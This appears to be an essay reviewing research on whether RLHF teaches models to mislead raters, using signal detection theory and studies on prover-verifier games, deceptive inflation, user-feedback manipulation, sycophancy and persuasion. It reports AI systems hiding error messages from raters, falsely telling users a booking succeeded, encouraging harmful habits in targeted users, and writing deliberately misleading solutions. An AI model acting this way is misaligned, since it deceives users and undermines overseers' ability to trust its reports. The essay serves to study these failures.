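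When Naboulsi added three more models, the difference fell to 42 points, and the new raw model fabricated more when asked for sources. The original raw models included a citation in only 5% to 21% of their answers, so they had few opportunities to invent one, and their low fabrication rates don't show that they were honest.

Naboulsi's answer to the question in the title is "possibly, but not proven". Naboulsi expected that if models invent sources because training rewards answers that look well supported, fabrication would rise fastest for questions with real but obscure sources. Instead, it rose at about the same rate for obscure sources as for well-known ones, and most of the rise had already happened by the end of the stage in which models imitate example answers, before any training on preferences. A simple scoring model that used only the surface features of citations rated the trained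 models' answers higher in 86% of pairs, but this fell to 52% when both answers had the same number of citations, because the model gave higher scores to answers with more citations.

Another, simpler explanation is that trained models follow instructions, so a model that is told to cite sources but can't look any up may invent them just to comply. Even with a perfect judge, separating these explanations would require training models with different rewards and comparing them, which Naboulsi did not do.

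### Questions without an agreed answer

Some outputs are neither right nor wrong by any standard that experts share. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) discusses a question about a material's fatigue life that requires assuming a maximum number of load cycles. The answer key is based on 10 million, but 1 million is an equally standard choice. If a rater approves an answer based on 1 million, grading against the key would count this as a false approval, even though the rater has not been misled.

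Researchers can sometimes repair such questions. Ansari and colleagues describe a physics problem whose answer differed by a factor of four depending on which of two common conventions the solver used. An expert fixed it by stating the convention in the question. More often, researchers remove the faulty questions, which left 116 of 202 in one of Ansari and colleagues' six sets. Removal makes the false approval rate more trustworthy, but the rate then covers only questions with clear answers, and people may be easier or harder to mislead on the rest.

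Researchers can also keep the disputed outputs and calculate the false approval rate in more than one way. Suppose experts agree that 50 answers are wrong and are divided over another 20. Raters approve 20 of the wrong answers and 14 of the disputed ones. The false approval rate is 40% without the disputed answers and 49% if they count as wrong. If the rate rises after training under both methods, the finding doesn't depend on who is right in the dispute. Similarly, Naboulsi counted every unverifiable citation as fabricated, and the effect of asking for sources remained about the same.

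Neither approach helps much with an essay on whether a city should build a tram line. Experts can check its figures and quotations, and if the city builds the line, its later use may settle some of the essay's predictions. But people who agree on these facts may still disagree about whether the line is worth the money. Chouldechova and colleagues similarly argue that safety has to be defined before anyone can measure it, and that people may reasonably contest the definition. Researchers can measure how often raters accept the essay's false claims, but to measure false approval of its conclusion, they must first decide what would make that conclusion wrong.

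## Fooled, lenient, or unable to read the work

Even with a perfect reference check, a rise in the false approval rate doesn't explain why raters approve more wrong work after training. The wrong outputs may have become more convincing. Raters may have become more lenient, approving correct and wrong work alike more readily. Or the work may have become so hard to check that raters are partly guessing. In these invented examples, each cause raises false approvals by the same 20 points:

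| | Correct approval rate ($h$) | False approval rate ($f$) | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70% | 40% | 0.78 |
| Wrong work becomes more convincing | 70% | 60% | 0.27 |
| Raters become more lenient | 85% | 60% | 0.78 |
| All work becomes harder to check | 65% | 60% | 0.13 |

The last column, $d'$ (pronounced "d-prime"), measures discriminability, which is how well raters tell correct outputs from wrong ones, however readily they approve.

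### Measuring discriminability and leniency

The measure comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell a signal from noise. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, explain the theory using news headlines, but it works the same way for a model's answers. Each answer gives the rater an impression of how likely it is to be right. Correct answers make a better impression on average, but some wrong ones seem better than some correct ones. The rater approves any answer whose impression reaches a certain threshold.

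Suppose the impressions made by correct outputs follow a bell curve, and those made by wrong outputs follow another with the same spread. Then $d'$ is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations:

$$d' = z(h) - z(f)$$

The function $z$ turns a rate into a position on a standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. *Weighing votes in human-machine collaboration for hazard recognition* (2022) uses this formula to measure how well people distinguish hazardous scenes from safe ones. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) applies the theory to people who decide whether to accept an AI's advice. It uses the rates at which people accept correct advice and incorrect advice, which closely resemble $h$ and $f$.

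A second formula locates the threshold:

$$t = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(h) + z(f)]$$

(The usual symbol is $c$, which already stands for verified correctness here.) Raters with a threshold of zero favour neither verdict, and those with a negative threshold lean towards approval.

Before training, $z(0.70)$ is 0.52 and $z(0.40)$ is −0.25, so $d'$ is about 0.78. When raters become more lenient, $z(0.85)$ is 1.04 and $z(0.60)$ is 0.25, so $d'$ is still about 0.78, but the threshold drops from −0.14 to −0.64. Raters can tell correct from wrong work as well as before, so the whole 20-point rise in false approvals comes from leniency.

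Simpler measures would wrongly suggest that raters have become slightly worse at telling correct outputs from wrong ones. The difference between $h$ and $f$ shrinks from 30 points to 25, and if half the outputs are wrong, raters' accuracy falls from 65% to 62.5%. Higham makes a similar criticism of misinformation research, where the difference between average ratings of true and false items can change just because people use the rating scale differently.

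The formula for $d'$ relies on the bell-curve assumption, which a single pair of rates can't test. If raters give graded scores, researchers don't need that assumption. They can calculate $h$ and $f$ at every cut-off on the scale and plot the pairs as a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under this curve is the chance that a random correct output scores higher than a random wrong one, with ties counting as half. Leniency moves the points along the curve, while a loss of discriminability flattens the curve.

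### A precedent from research on false news

The browser game *Bad News* is meant to make people better at recognising false news by having them play someone who spreads it. Several research teams found that people rated false headlines as less reliable after playing, and concluded that the game worked.

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham re-analysed five studies of *Bad News* and a similar game, *Go Viral!*, using ROC curves. In one experiment, the area under the curve was 0.88 both before and after the game, but players became more sceptical of headlines in general, including true ones. Across the five studies, the games made people more sceptical but didn't improve their ability to tell true headlines from false ones significantly more than playing Tetris or doing nothing. One of the original papers left out the ratings of true headlines, so its readers couldn't have noticed the problem. A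 study of RLHF that reports only false approvals similarly leaves out how often evaluators approve correct answers.

Researchers still disagree about the games. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) re-analysed 33 experiments with about 37,000 participants and reached the opposite conclusion, that games and videos of this kind improve discrimination and don't make people more sceptical overall. *Re-Examining the Bad News Game*, by Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, tested *Bad News* on 150 people of Indian nationality. An earlier study in India had found a clear improvement, but it used one set of headlines before the game and another afterwards, so the second set might have been easier. Seabrooke and colleagues swapped the sets for about half the participants and found no significant change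 in either discrimination or scepticism. Both sides use signal detection theory, so they agree that the distinction between discrimination and scepticism matters but disagree about the evidence.

Discrimination seemed to improve slightly among the 13,564 players in the first study of *Bad News*, but they may simply have become more sceptical of all headlines. The true headlines were about well-known events and already had very high ratings, while the false ones were more ambiguous, so a general increase in scepticism would mostly affect the false ones. Raters of AI outputs could similarly seem to get worse at discrimination when they have only become more lenient, because if they already approve nearly all correct work, more leniency adds almost only false approvals. Estimates of $d'$ are also unreliable when $h$ is near 100%, because a tiny change in $h$ then makes a large difference to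 $z(h)$.

### Whether leniency counts as exploitation

The tone of an answer can affect whether people approve it, whether or not it is right. Wen and colleagues cite earlier research in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive or verbose. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators tended to treat dense answers with many references as better, even when the references were irrelevant or not credible. If training makes all of a model's answers sound more authoritative, raters may approve more of both the correct and the wrong ones.

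We could describe this as raters lowering their threshold, or as every answer making a better impression while the threshold stays the same. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham show that the two descriptions predict exactly the same approval rates. The experiment's design can help decide between them. If raters see old and new outputs in a random order and don't know which is which, they can't set out to be more lenient with the new ones, so any difference must start with something in the outputs.

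There is a good argument for calling this exploitation, because training has changed the outputs and raters now approve 60 of every 100 wrong answers instead of 40 as a result. The model's correct answers sound more confident too, but that doesn't help someone who relied on one of the extra 20 wrong ones. If developers use these ratings for further training, they will reward the confident tone again.

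On the other hand, raters haven't lost any ability to judge the work, and they now wrongly reject fewer correct answers. If 90% of the answers are correct, the same shift in leniency reduces the raters' overall error rate from 31% to 19.5%, so it seems odd to say that the model is exploiting them.

Approval that wrong answers win because raters are lenient is still rater exploitation by the definition used here, but the remedy is different. If half the answers are wrong and $d'$ is 0.78, raters with the best possible threshold are right about 65% of the time. The lenient raters, at 62.5%, can reach that level just by being stricter. A warning that makes people suspicious of everything might be what they need, even though it is a poor result for a news game. If wrong answers have become more convincing and $d'$ has fallen to 0.27, the best possible threshold gives only about 55%. Stricter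 raters would then reject more wrong answers but also more correct ones, so raters need better ways to check the work, such as more time or expert help.

Training might also make raters stricter. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five AI models check an assistant's recommendations, such as a restaurant that had to suit the user's budget. They kept the recommendation and the evidence the same but varied the assistant's account of how carefully it had checked. The AI checkers caught nearly every wrong recommendation regardless of the account, but they rejected more correct ones when it was more elaborate. The most susceptible model's rejection rate for correct recommendations rose from 58% to 96%. Human raters may react differently, and the errors were easy to catch because the evidence against them was always visible. Still, the experiment is a reason not to assume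 that signs of diligence always win approval.

### Were the raters in the main experiment more lenient?

Wen and colleagues don't report how often raters approved correct programs, but we can estimate it from their other figures. Before training, about 65% of the programs were wrong and raters approved 29.6% of those, so about 19% of all programs were wrong but approved. Raters misjudged 31.3% of all programs, so the other 12% must have been correct programs that they rejected. Since about 35% of the programs were correct, raters rejected about a third of the correct ones and approved about 65%.

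The same calculation works for the reading task if we assume the model was about 52% accurate before training. The changes in approval and error rates then give the correct approval rate after training.

| | $h$ before | $h$ after | $f$ before | $f$ after | $d'$ before | $d'$ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 55% | 46% | 41% | 65% | 0.4 | −0.5 |
| Reading, general reward | 65% | 67% | 47% | 70% | 0.5 | −0.1 |
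| Programming | 65% | 65% | 30% | 48% | 0.9 | 0.4 |

These are rough estimates. Wen and colleagues calculated $f$ only on questions the model got wrong both times, while the error rates cover all questions, and the samples are small, so each $d'$ could be off by 0.2 or more. But raters approved about as much of the correct work as before in two setups and less in the third. If leniency were the main cause, they would have approved considerably more of it. So the raters in this experiment mostly became worse at telling correct from wrong work.

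A negative $d'$ means that raters approved wrong answers more often than correct ones. If the work were merely hard to check, $d'$ would normally fall towards zero but not below it, so difficulty in checking probably does not fully explain the result with the task-specific reward. The programming result is more ambiguous because $d'$ stayed above zero and the trained model's programs were also less readable.

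### When "unsure" counts as rejection

Because Wen and colleagues counted "unsure" as rejection, a small change in their raters' confidence can look like a change of verdict.

Suppose raters judge 100 wrong answers. They approve 40, reject 30 and are unsure about 30. After training, they become slightly more confident about 20 of the answers they were unsure about, moving from 50% to 75%, while all their other ratings stay the same. The size of the rise in false approvals now depends on what the researchers do with "unsure":

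| Treatment of "unsure" | $f$ before | $f$ after | Rise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts as rejection | 40% | 60% | 20 |
| Left out | 57% | 67% | 10 |
| Counts as approval | 70% | 70% | 0 |

*Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) takes the second approach. Participants judged whether their teammates were humans or AI systems, and the paper reports the "Not sure" answers but leaves them out of the signal detection analysis. This avoids forcing a verdict on anyone, but the drawback is that the two rates cover different sets of cases when the number of unsure answers changes.

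The right choice depends on what the ratings are for. If a company releases only work that a rater has approved, an unsure rater blocks a wrong answer, and losing that block is a real failure. If the question is whether people now believe wrong answers they used to disbelieve, the 20-point rise is misleading, because nobody in the example has gone from disbelief to belief.

In Wen and colleagues' experiment, this problem probably matters less for the reading task, where raters approved more wrong answers with 100% confidence, because a slight nudge wouldn't move someone that far from "unsure". For programs, the increase was mainly at 75%, the first level above the cut-off, so some of the 18-point rise could come from raters who had been unsure. But if raters had just become more willing to commit, they should also have approved more correct programs, and by the estimate above they didn't.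 A full ROC analysis could settle this, but it would need confidence ratings for correct programs as well as wrong ones, and Wen and colleagues' confidence chart covers only wrong outputs.

### Training for correctness can make work harder to check

The third explanation, that work becomes harder to check, doesn't require training on approval. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family to solve grade-school mathematics problems. In one version of the training, a program rewarded the model only if its final answer matched the key, with no input from human raters or a reward model imitating them.

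The model became much better at the problems, but it also began solving each one in several ways, which made its written solutions longer. Later in training, the solutions became largely unintelligible even when the answer was right.

Kirchner and colleagues then tested whether people could still check the solutions. They recruited 75 people, whom they call trainers, paid them for completing the task rather than for being right, and limited each to four hours to reduce fatigue. The trainers had 45 seconds to judge each solution without a calculator, scratch paper or the internet, and had to guess if time ran out. After excluding four people who did no better than chance, the researchers had 15,983 judgments.

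People reliably told correct from incorrect solutions before this training. Afterwards, they were less accurate and took longer. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that they made nearly twice as many errors on the highly optimised solutions. Their accuracy fell most on problems that the model couldn't reliably solve, where checking matters most.

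Each person saw equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from each version of the model, so the fall in accuracy can't be due to a change in how often the model was right. The even split also makes accuracy the average of $h$ and $1-f$, and Kirchner and colleagues don't report $h$ and $f$ separately. If accuracy fell by 15 points, for example, false approvals might have risen by 30 points with no change in correct approvals. Or correct approvals might have fallen by 30 points with no change in false approvals. In the second case, the solutions would be harder to use, but people would approve no more wrong work than before.

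### Training a model to write checkable solutions

To make the solutions readable again, Kirchner and colleagues added a second, much smaller model called a verifier. In the main experiments, it had about a thousandth of the larger model's computing power in its initial training. The method is a kind of game, played in rounds:

1. The verifier learns to predict which solutions are correct, using examples with known answers.
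2. The larger model, called the prover, writes new solutions in one of two roles. In the "helpful" role, it earns the most for solutions that are correct and convince the verifier. In the "sneaky" role, it earns the most for solutions that are wrong and convince the verifier.
3. The new solutions, including the misleading ones, join the verifier's training examples for the next round, so a trick that worked once is less likely to work again.

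The idea is that a small model, somewhat like a person in a hurry, has limited ability to follow a complicated argument, so solutions it can check should also suit human readers. This worked for the helpful solutions. By the end of training, people judged them as accurately as they had judged the original model's solutions, and the model solved more problems than before. But it improved only about half as much as it did with training for correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a "legibility tax".

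The sneaky solutions became subtler over the rounds. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. An early sneaky solution worked out Shawna's age correctly but then multiplied 5 by 9 and got 36. A later one made no arithmetic mistakes but used "five times" for both steps, which made the father 75. To catch the later error, a reader has to compare the solution with the wording of the problem.

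People were also less accurate on sneaky solutions from later rounds, but Kirchner and colleagues warn that this result comes from a flawed pilot study. Only ten people took part, and they had at most one minute per solution. They judged the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue could have caused the decline, or practice could have hidden part of it. The sneaky role also rewards wrong answers directly, unlike ordinary RLHF. The decline is therefore weak evidence that learning to mislead a small model can also make a model better at misleading people, and it doesn't show how often ordinary training teaches models to mislead people.

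The same pilot included a version closer to RLHF, in which the prover's reward was the verifier's score, whether or not the answer was right. Human accuracy didn't differ significantly across three rounds of this training. This doesn't show that such training is harmless, because the pilot compared successive trained versions with each other, used only ten raters, and had the same design flaws.

In a February 2026 follow-up, *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee try to remove the loss of accuracy by dividing the work between two models. A solver learns only to get the right answer, and a translator then rewrites its solution so that a small verifier can check it, keeping the same final answer. If the solver's answer is wrong, the translator loses reward for making it unusually convincing.

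On a test of 1,024 grade-school problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time alone and 56.9% with the translator. A model that Kim and Lee trained with a method similar to the older one was right only 22.3% of the time. This much larger gap is partly due to their setup, which used small models and didn't let the older method's prover reason before writing its solution. They report that the translated solutions generally became shorter and more structured, but they ran no human study, so it is still unknown whether people check these solutions more accurately.

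### Approval need not be the training target

A fall in raters' accuracy after training is not enough to show that approval was the training target. Kirchner and colleagues saw such a fall in a model whose reward depended only on the answer key. Had they published the accuracy figures without describing the reward, readers familiar with the worry about RLHF might well have concluded that the model had learned to win approval. A rise in false approvals isn't enough either, because people who can't follow a solution may approve it by guessing. If correctness training caused such a rise, it would still count as rater exploitation, but training on human approval would not be the cause.

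Raters' speed and confidence can also help explain why they approve wrong answers. If the work has become harder to follow, we might expect raters to take longer and be less sure of their verdicts. If wrong answers have become more persuasive, raters should approve them confidently, as raters did on Wen and colleagues' reading task. Raters on the programming task look more like they had trouble following the work, since they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and approved the wrong ones mainly at 75% confidence.

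A more direct test is to train the same starting model twice, once for approval and once for correctness, and compare the changes in false approvals. Wen and colleagues ran this comparison as a control, and false approvals rose much less when the reward was true correctness. If reinforcement learning made programs harder to check regardless of the reward, false approvals should have risen similarly in both versions of the programming model. So the reward based on two easy tests probably caused most of the 18-point increase, even if it did so partly by producing programs that people struggled to read.

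## Satisfaction against results when raters cannot see the outcome

The outputs in the experiments so far were already right or wrong when a rater read them, so someone with enough time or knowledge could have caught the mistakes. Raters often can't check advice this way. A customer who asks a chatbot which television to buy can rate the conversation as soon as it ends, but only finds out whether the advice was good after buying one.

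The measure still works if the eventual outcome replaces the answer key. The false approval rate is then the share of bad advice that people rated well at the time. Results usually come in degrees, though, so researchers tend to compare average ratings with average results. Outcomes also depend on luck. Someone who follows sound advice to buy travel insurance loses the premium if nothing goes wrong on the trip. Luck averages out over many cases, as long as it affects both versions of the model equally.

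### Hidden errors and deceptive inflation

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes mathematically what RLHF does when raters see only part of what happened. In their model, a rater sees a record such as a log file, forms a belief about the events behind it, and tends to prefer the record that suggests the better result. More time wouldn't help this rater find an error message that is missing from the log.

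Standard RLHF treats the rater's choices as if the rater had seen everything. Given enough comparisons, it therefore learns how good each course of events looks instead of how good it is. Lang and colleagues call the excess an overestimation error when events look better than they are, and the shortfall an underestimation error when they look worse. Averaged over everything the model does,

$$\text{apparent value} - \text{true value} = \text{overestimation} - \text{underestimation}$$

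When answers are either right or wrong and raters are sure of their verdicts, the approval gap follows from this equation. Overestimation is then the share of outputs that are wrong but approved, and underestimation is the share that are correct but rejected.

A model that RLHF has perfectly trained to do what looks best has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than a model that does what is truly best, unless one of them happens to be best in both respects. Apparent value minus true value is therefore larger for the RLHF model, so it must cause more overestimation, less underestimation, or both. The first possibility is *deceptive inflation*, in which a model looks better than the alternative partly because raters overestimate it more. The second is *overjustification*, in which a model gives up some true value to avoid looking worse than it is. Neither term implies that the model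 intends anything.

In one example, an AI assistant has to install CUDA, a piece of Nvidia software, and the rater sees only the log. The assistant can add a short command that discards error messages. If nothing about CUDA appears in the log, the rater can't tell whether the assistant skipped the installation or hid a failure.

Suppose the installation succeeds half the time. Success is worth 6 points, skipping the installation 0, a visible failure −5, and a hidden failure −6 because the user doesn't know there is anything to fix. A trusting rater puts the chance that a silent log hides a failure at 10%, and a suspicious rater puts it at 90%.

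| Assistant's choice | True average value | As it looks to a trusting rater | As it looks to a suspicious rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip CUDA | 0 | −0.6 | −5.4 |
| Install it and show errors | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Install it and hide errors | 0 | 2.7 | 0.3 |

The assistant learns to hide errors when its feedback comes from the trusting rater, and to show them when it comes from the suspicious one. In Lang and colleagues' small simulation of the CUDA example, the assistant switched between hiding and showing errors at exactly the level of suspicion their theory predicted.

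However, a rater's suspicion doesn't always help. In the second example, a successful installation leaves no trace in the log by default. If the rater suspects that a missing entry means the installation failed, the assistant learns to produce a long, detailed log that the rater would rather not read.

Lang and colleagues also tried giving the training algorithm information about what the rater could see and would believe. Ordinary RLHF produced the wrong behaviour in all four cases they tested, while the corrected version produced the best behaviour in three. The correction can fail when two different events leave identical records, because no amount of feedback can then show how much the rater values each one. All of these tests used a simulated rater, so they didn't measure approval or correctness with real people.

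### Training on feedback from simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) found similar behaviour in language models. They trained models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which companies can collect from users for free. In one setting, a chatbot tried to make a booking, such as a flight, and the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad feedback when the chatbot mentioned the error. The chatbot learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded, to carry on as if it hadn't tried, or to talk them out of the trip.

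The users were all AI models, so this study didn't measure approval or correctness with real people either. Williams and colleagues used about 128,000 opening prompts across four settings, which also included therapy-style conversations, advice on risky choices and political questions. The main model was already safety-trained and at first behaved well in nearly all of these settings, but it learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds of training.

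The therapy experiments also varied the share of users who would reward the chatbot for encouraging a harmful habit. Even when only 2% of users would, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encourage the habit, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

A measurement of false approvals could easily miss targeting like this. If the rate rises by 50 percentage points among 2% of users and doesn't change among the rest, the overall rate rises by only 1 point. If the overall rate starts at around 40%, researchers would need ratings of roughly 19,000 wrong answers in each round to distinguish that rise from chance with reasonable confidence. Standard tests may miss it too. The trained models often scored no worse than the original on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, and when 2% of users were susceptible, the difference disappeared.

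Williams and colleagues had limited success in preventing the behaviour. Mixing in existing safety data had little effect, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Having another AI model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, this filtering stopped the chatbot from lying, but the chatbot learned to steer users away from booking instead, which is harder to detect.

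A paid rater is usually harder to target than a user because the model has no information about who will rate its answer. It can learn only tricks that work on raters in general.

### Shopping advice rated before and after the outcome

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured both satisfaction and results in an experiment with real people. A shopper sees three products, such as televisions, and needs one feature, such as 8K resolution. The shopper can't see the features and has to ask a chatbot, which has a table of prices and features with some entries marked "not specified".

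Liang and colleagues score the result, which they call true utility, as follows:

- A shopper who buys nothing scores 0.
- A shopper who buys a product without the required feature scores −1.
- Any other shopper scores the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. Paying $1,860 when a suitable television costs $1,438 scores 0.77.

The chatbots were trained on simulated ratings. A larger AI model, Llama-3.1-70B, played a shopper who visited two shops and picked the one with the better service. For ordinary RLHF, the shopper picked right after it had finished the conversations and decided what to buy. For the alternative, called hindsight simulation, it first found out how its purchase had turned out. Each kind of training used 10,000 comparisons.

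With simulated shoppers, one model trained on immediate ratings averaged 0.97 for satisfaction and −0.71 for results, on a scale from −1 to 1. The same model trained with simulated outcomes averaged 0.41 for satisfaction and 0.18 for results. In one example, two televisions had 8K resolution and a third, at $1,010, had no resolution specified. The model trained on immediate ratings recommended the third as the cheapest 8K option, and the shopper bought it. The model trained with simulated outcomes recommended the cheaper of the two 8K televisions.

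For the human study, Liang and colleagues recruited 200 people online. Each person worked through one shopping scenario with one of two trained versions of Llama-3-8B. Participants asked the model about the required feature or the price, decided what to buy, and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product had the feature they needed. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product, which gave the regret rate.

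| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The first row shows the ratings a company would get if it asked customters to rate each chat as it ended. The two models look equally good because their ratings differ by only 0.05 points, and chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 0.14. In ratings given after the outcome, the models are more than a point apart.

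Liang and colleagues don't report how many people bought an unsuitable product, but the averages and standard deviations of the utility scores allow an estimate. About half of the people advised by the first model must have bought one, compared with between 6% and 15% of those advised by the second. Immediate satisfaction had no detectable relationship with results for the first model ($p = 0.47$), while for the second, more satisfied people tended to have better results ($p = 0.0005$).

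This doesn't quite measure false approvals, because it doesn't separate the first ratings of people who bought unsuitable products from everyone else's. It also compares two trained models without ratings of the model from before either kind of training, so we can't tell how much of the poor result came from training on immediate ratings. In the simulations, satisfaction rose and utility fell as that training went on, which suggests that a lot of it did. An automatic test gives some further evidence. Llama-3-8B correctly identified whether answers contained fabrications 57% of the time before training, 50% after training on immediate ratings and 58% after training with simulated outcomes.

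An AI model supplied the training feedback, so Liang and colleagues tested whether advice that satisfies a simulated shopper also satisfies people. They had 30 people judge each of ten pairs of shops, and the majority agreed with the AI model every time. This is encouraging, but if the true rate of agreement between the majority and the model were only 74%, ten agreements out of ten would still happen about 5% of the time.

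The chatbots' replies in the human study were also written in advance, so participants who doubted a claim couldn't question the chatbot about it. Participants only read that the product lacked a feature, which may affect satisfaction differently from spending their own money on a disappointing television and living with it.

Simulated outcomes show the rater only part of what happened, so training with them can still reward a chatbot for leaving things out. Liang and colleagues give the example of a shopper who needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot trained with simulated outcomes said that only the $950 model had them, but a $770 model did too. The shopper would have been satisfied even after seeing the outcome, because the dishwasher had the right racks and nothing revealed the cheaper model.

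The simulated outcomes don't have to be very accurate. The chatbot's claims don't affect them, so the chatbot gains nothing by distorting the rater's expectations. When a much smaller model simulated the outcomes, average utility in the simulated tests was 0.12 instead of 0.18, still far better than −0.71.

### Persuasion and factual accuracy

A shopper eventually finds out whether a television has 8K resolution, but someone whose political opinion changes after a conversation may never get a similar correction. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with AI models that tried to persuade them of a particular position. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

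To make the models more persuasive, the researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much people's opinions would change. At each turn, the AI model wrote at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one predicted to change the person's opinion most. This is a simple way to optimise for a human response without changing the AI model itself.

Hackenburg and colleagues report that conversations with two open models already shifted opinions by an average of 7.3 points. Using the reward model to choose replies added 2.32 points to that shift and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points. Training the same models to imitate earlier persuasive conversations raised accuracy by 4.89 points but produced no detectable gain in persuasion.

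The difference was much larger between two versions of GPT-4o. The March 2025 version shifted opinions by 3.50 points more than the August 2024 version, and the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.53 points lower. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute this to OpenAI's later training of the model, but OpenAI hasn't disclosed exactly what changed, so the comparison can't show that training on human approval was responsible.

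The most persuasive conversations contained the most factual claims, and models that made more claims also got more of them wrong. When the researchers told the March version of GPT-4o to focus on information, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62% were accurate. With other instructions, it made fewer than 10, and 78% were accurate. Still, false claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people. When the researchers explicitly told one model to make things up, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.51 percentage points, but it didn't become more persuasive.

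Optimising for persuasion can therefore produce more false statements even if falsehood earns no reward. The researchers estimate that an AI system combining the most persuasive methods would make 22.1 claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate. That is six or seven inaccurate claims, compared with about one in the study's average conversation.

The study measured changes in real people's beliefs, but not their approval. An AI model with web search checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims, and its scores agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample (correlation 0.84). But the positions were political opinions with no correct answer, and the study didn't record whether participants believed each false claim. It therefore can't be used to calculate a false approval rate.

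It also suggests that prewritten replies, like those in the shopping study, could understate a chatbot's influence. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. A month later, more than a third of the conversation's effect remained.

### How training amplifies a preference for agreement

Raters can also prefer an answer because it agrees with the person who asked. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (February 2026), Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia analyse how a slight preference of this kind can grow during training. They take prompts in which the user has a false belief and divide the possible answers into those that agree with the user and those that correct the mistake.

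In their idealised version of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each answer by $e^{\beta r}$, where $r$ is the answer's reward and $\beta$ is how strongly training pursues reward, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose a model agrees with the false belief in 20% of its answers, and raters prefer agreement to correction 60% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, agreeing answers then get a reward about 0.4 points higher, because $e^{0.4}$ is about 1.5, the ratio of 60 to 40. If $p$ is the share of agreeing answers before training, the share afterwards is

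$$\frac{p \times 1.5^{\beta}}{p \times 1.5^{\beta} + (1-p)}$$

With $\beta = 1$, agreement rises from 20% to 27%. With $\beta = 5$, it rises to about 65%, although the raters' preference is still only 60 to 40. With the same $\beta$, a model that agreed only 1% of the time would reach about 7%, so the increase in percentage points is smaller if the model rarely endorses the mistake at first.

Real answers within each group get different rewards, so the strength of raters' preference in each pair matters. Suppose 60% of raters prefer the agreeing answer for nine pairs in ten, but only 1% do for the tenth. Raters then prefer agreement in about 54% of all comparisons, but agreeing answers get a slightly lower average reward than correcting ones because the strong preference in the tenth pair outweighs the mild ones. Light training would therefore reduce sycophancy, though stronger training could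 still increase it if a few agreeing answers had exceptionally high rewards.

To find out how common the problem is, Shapira and colleagues took a set of factual questions that included a user's mistake or challenge. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. They then had a language model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of answers grew, the chosen answer agreed with the user more often on the questions where agreeing answers had scored higher, and less often on the rest.

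This experiment had a reference for correctness but collected no new human ratings, so it did not measure approval or correctness with real people. It gives evidence that existing reward models favour agreement on many questions, but not that a human rater would approve of the resulting answers.

The paper also proposes subtracting a penalty from the reward when an answer endorses a false belief. The penalty would be just large enough to keep such answers from becoming more common than they were before training. Shapira and colleagues prove that this penalty changes the trained model as little as possible while preventing that increase, but they didn't test it. It would need a reliable way to detect agreement, and the model might learn during training to exploit the detector's mistakes.

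They suspect that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, since someone with a mistaken belief may prefer to see it confirmed. This is still a conjecture, but users do rate answers to their own prompts when companies collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

### The signals behind the GPT-4o update

The reward behind OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o in April 2025 used clicks of this kind. In a passage quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, OpenAI explained that the update's changes had weakened its main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". The clicks were often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But a click records what a user thinks of an answer at that moment. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that it had focused too much on short-term feedback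 and hadn't fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

Before the release, users reacted favourably in A/B tests, in which a small number of users got the new model while others kept the old one. According to OpenAI, the model also generally did well on offline evaluations, which are run without live users, including tests of its behaviour.

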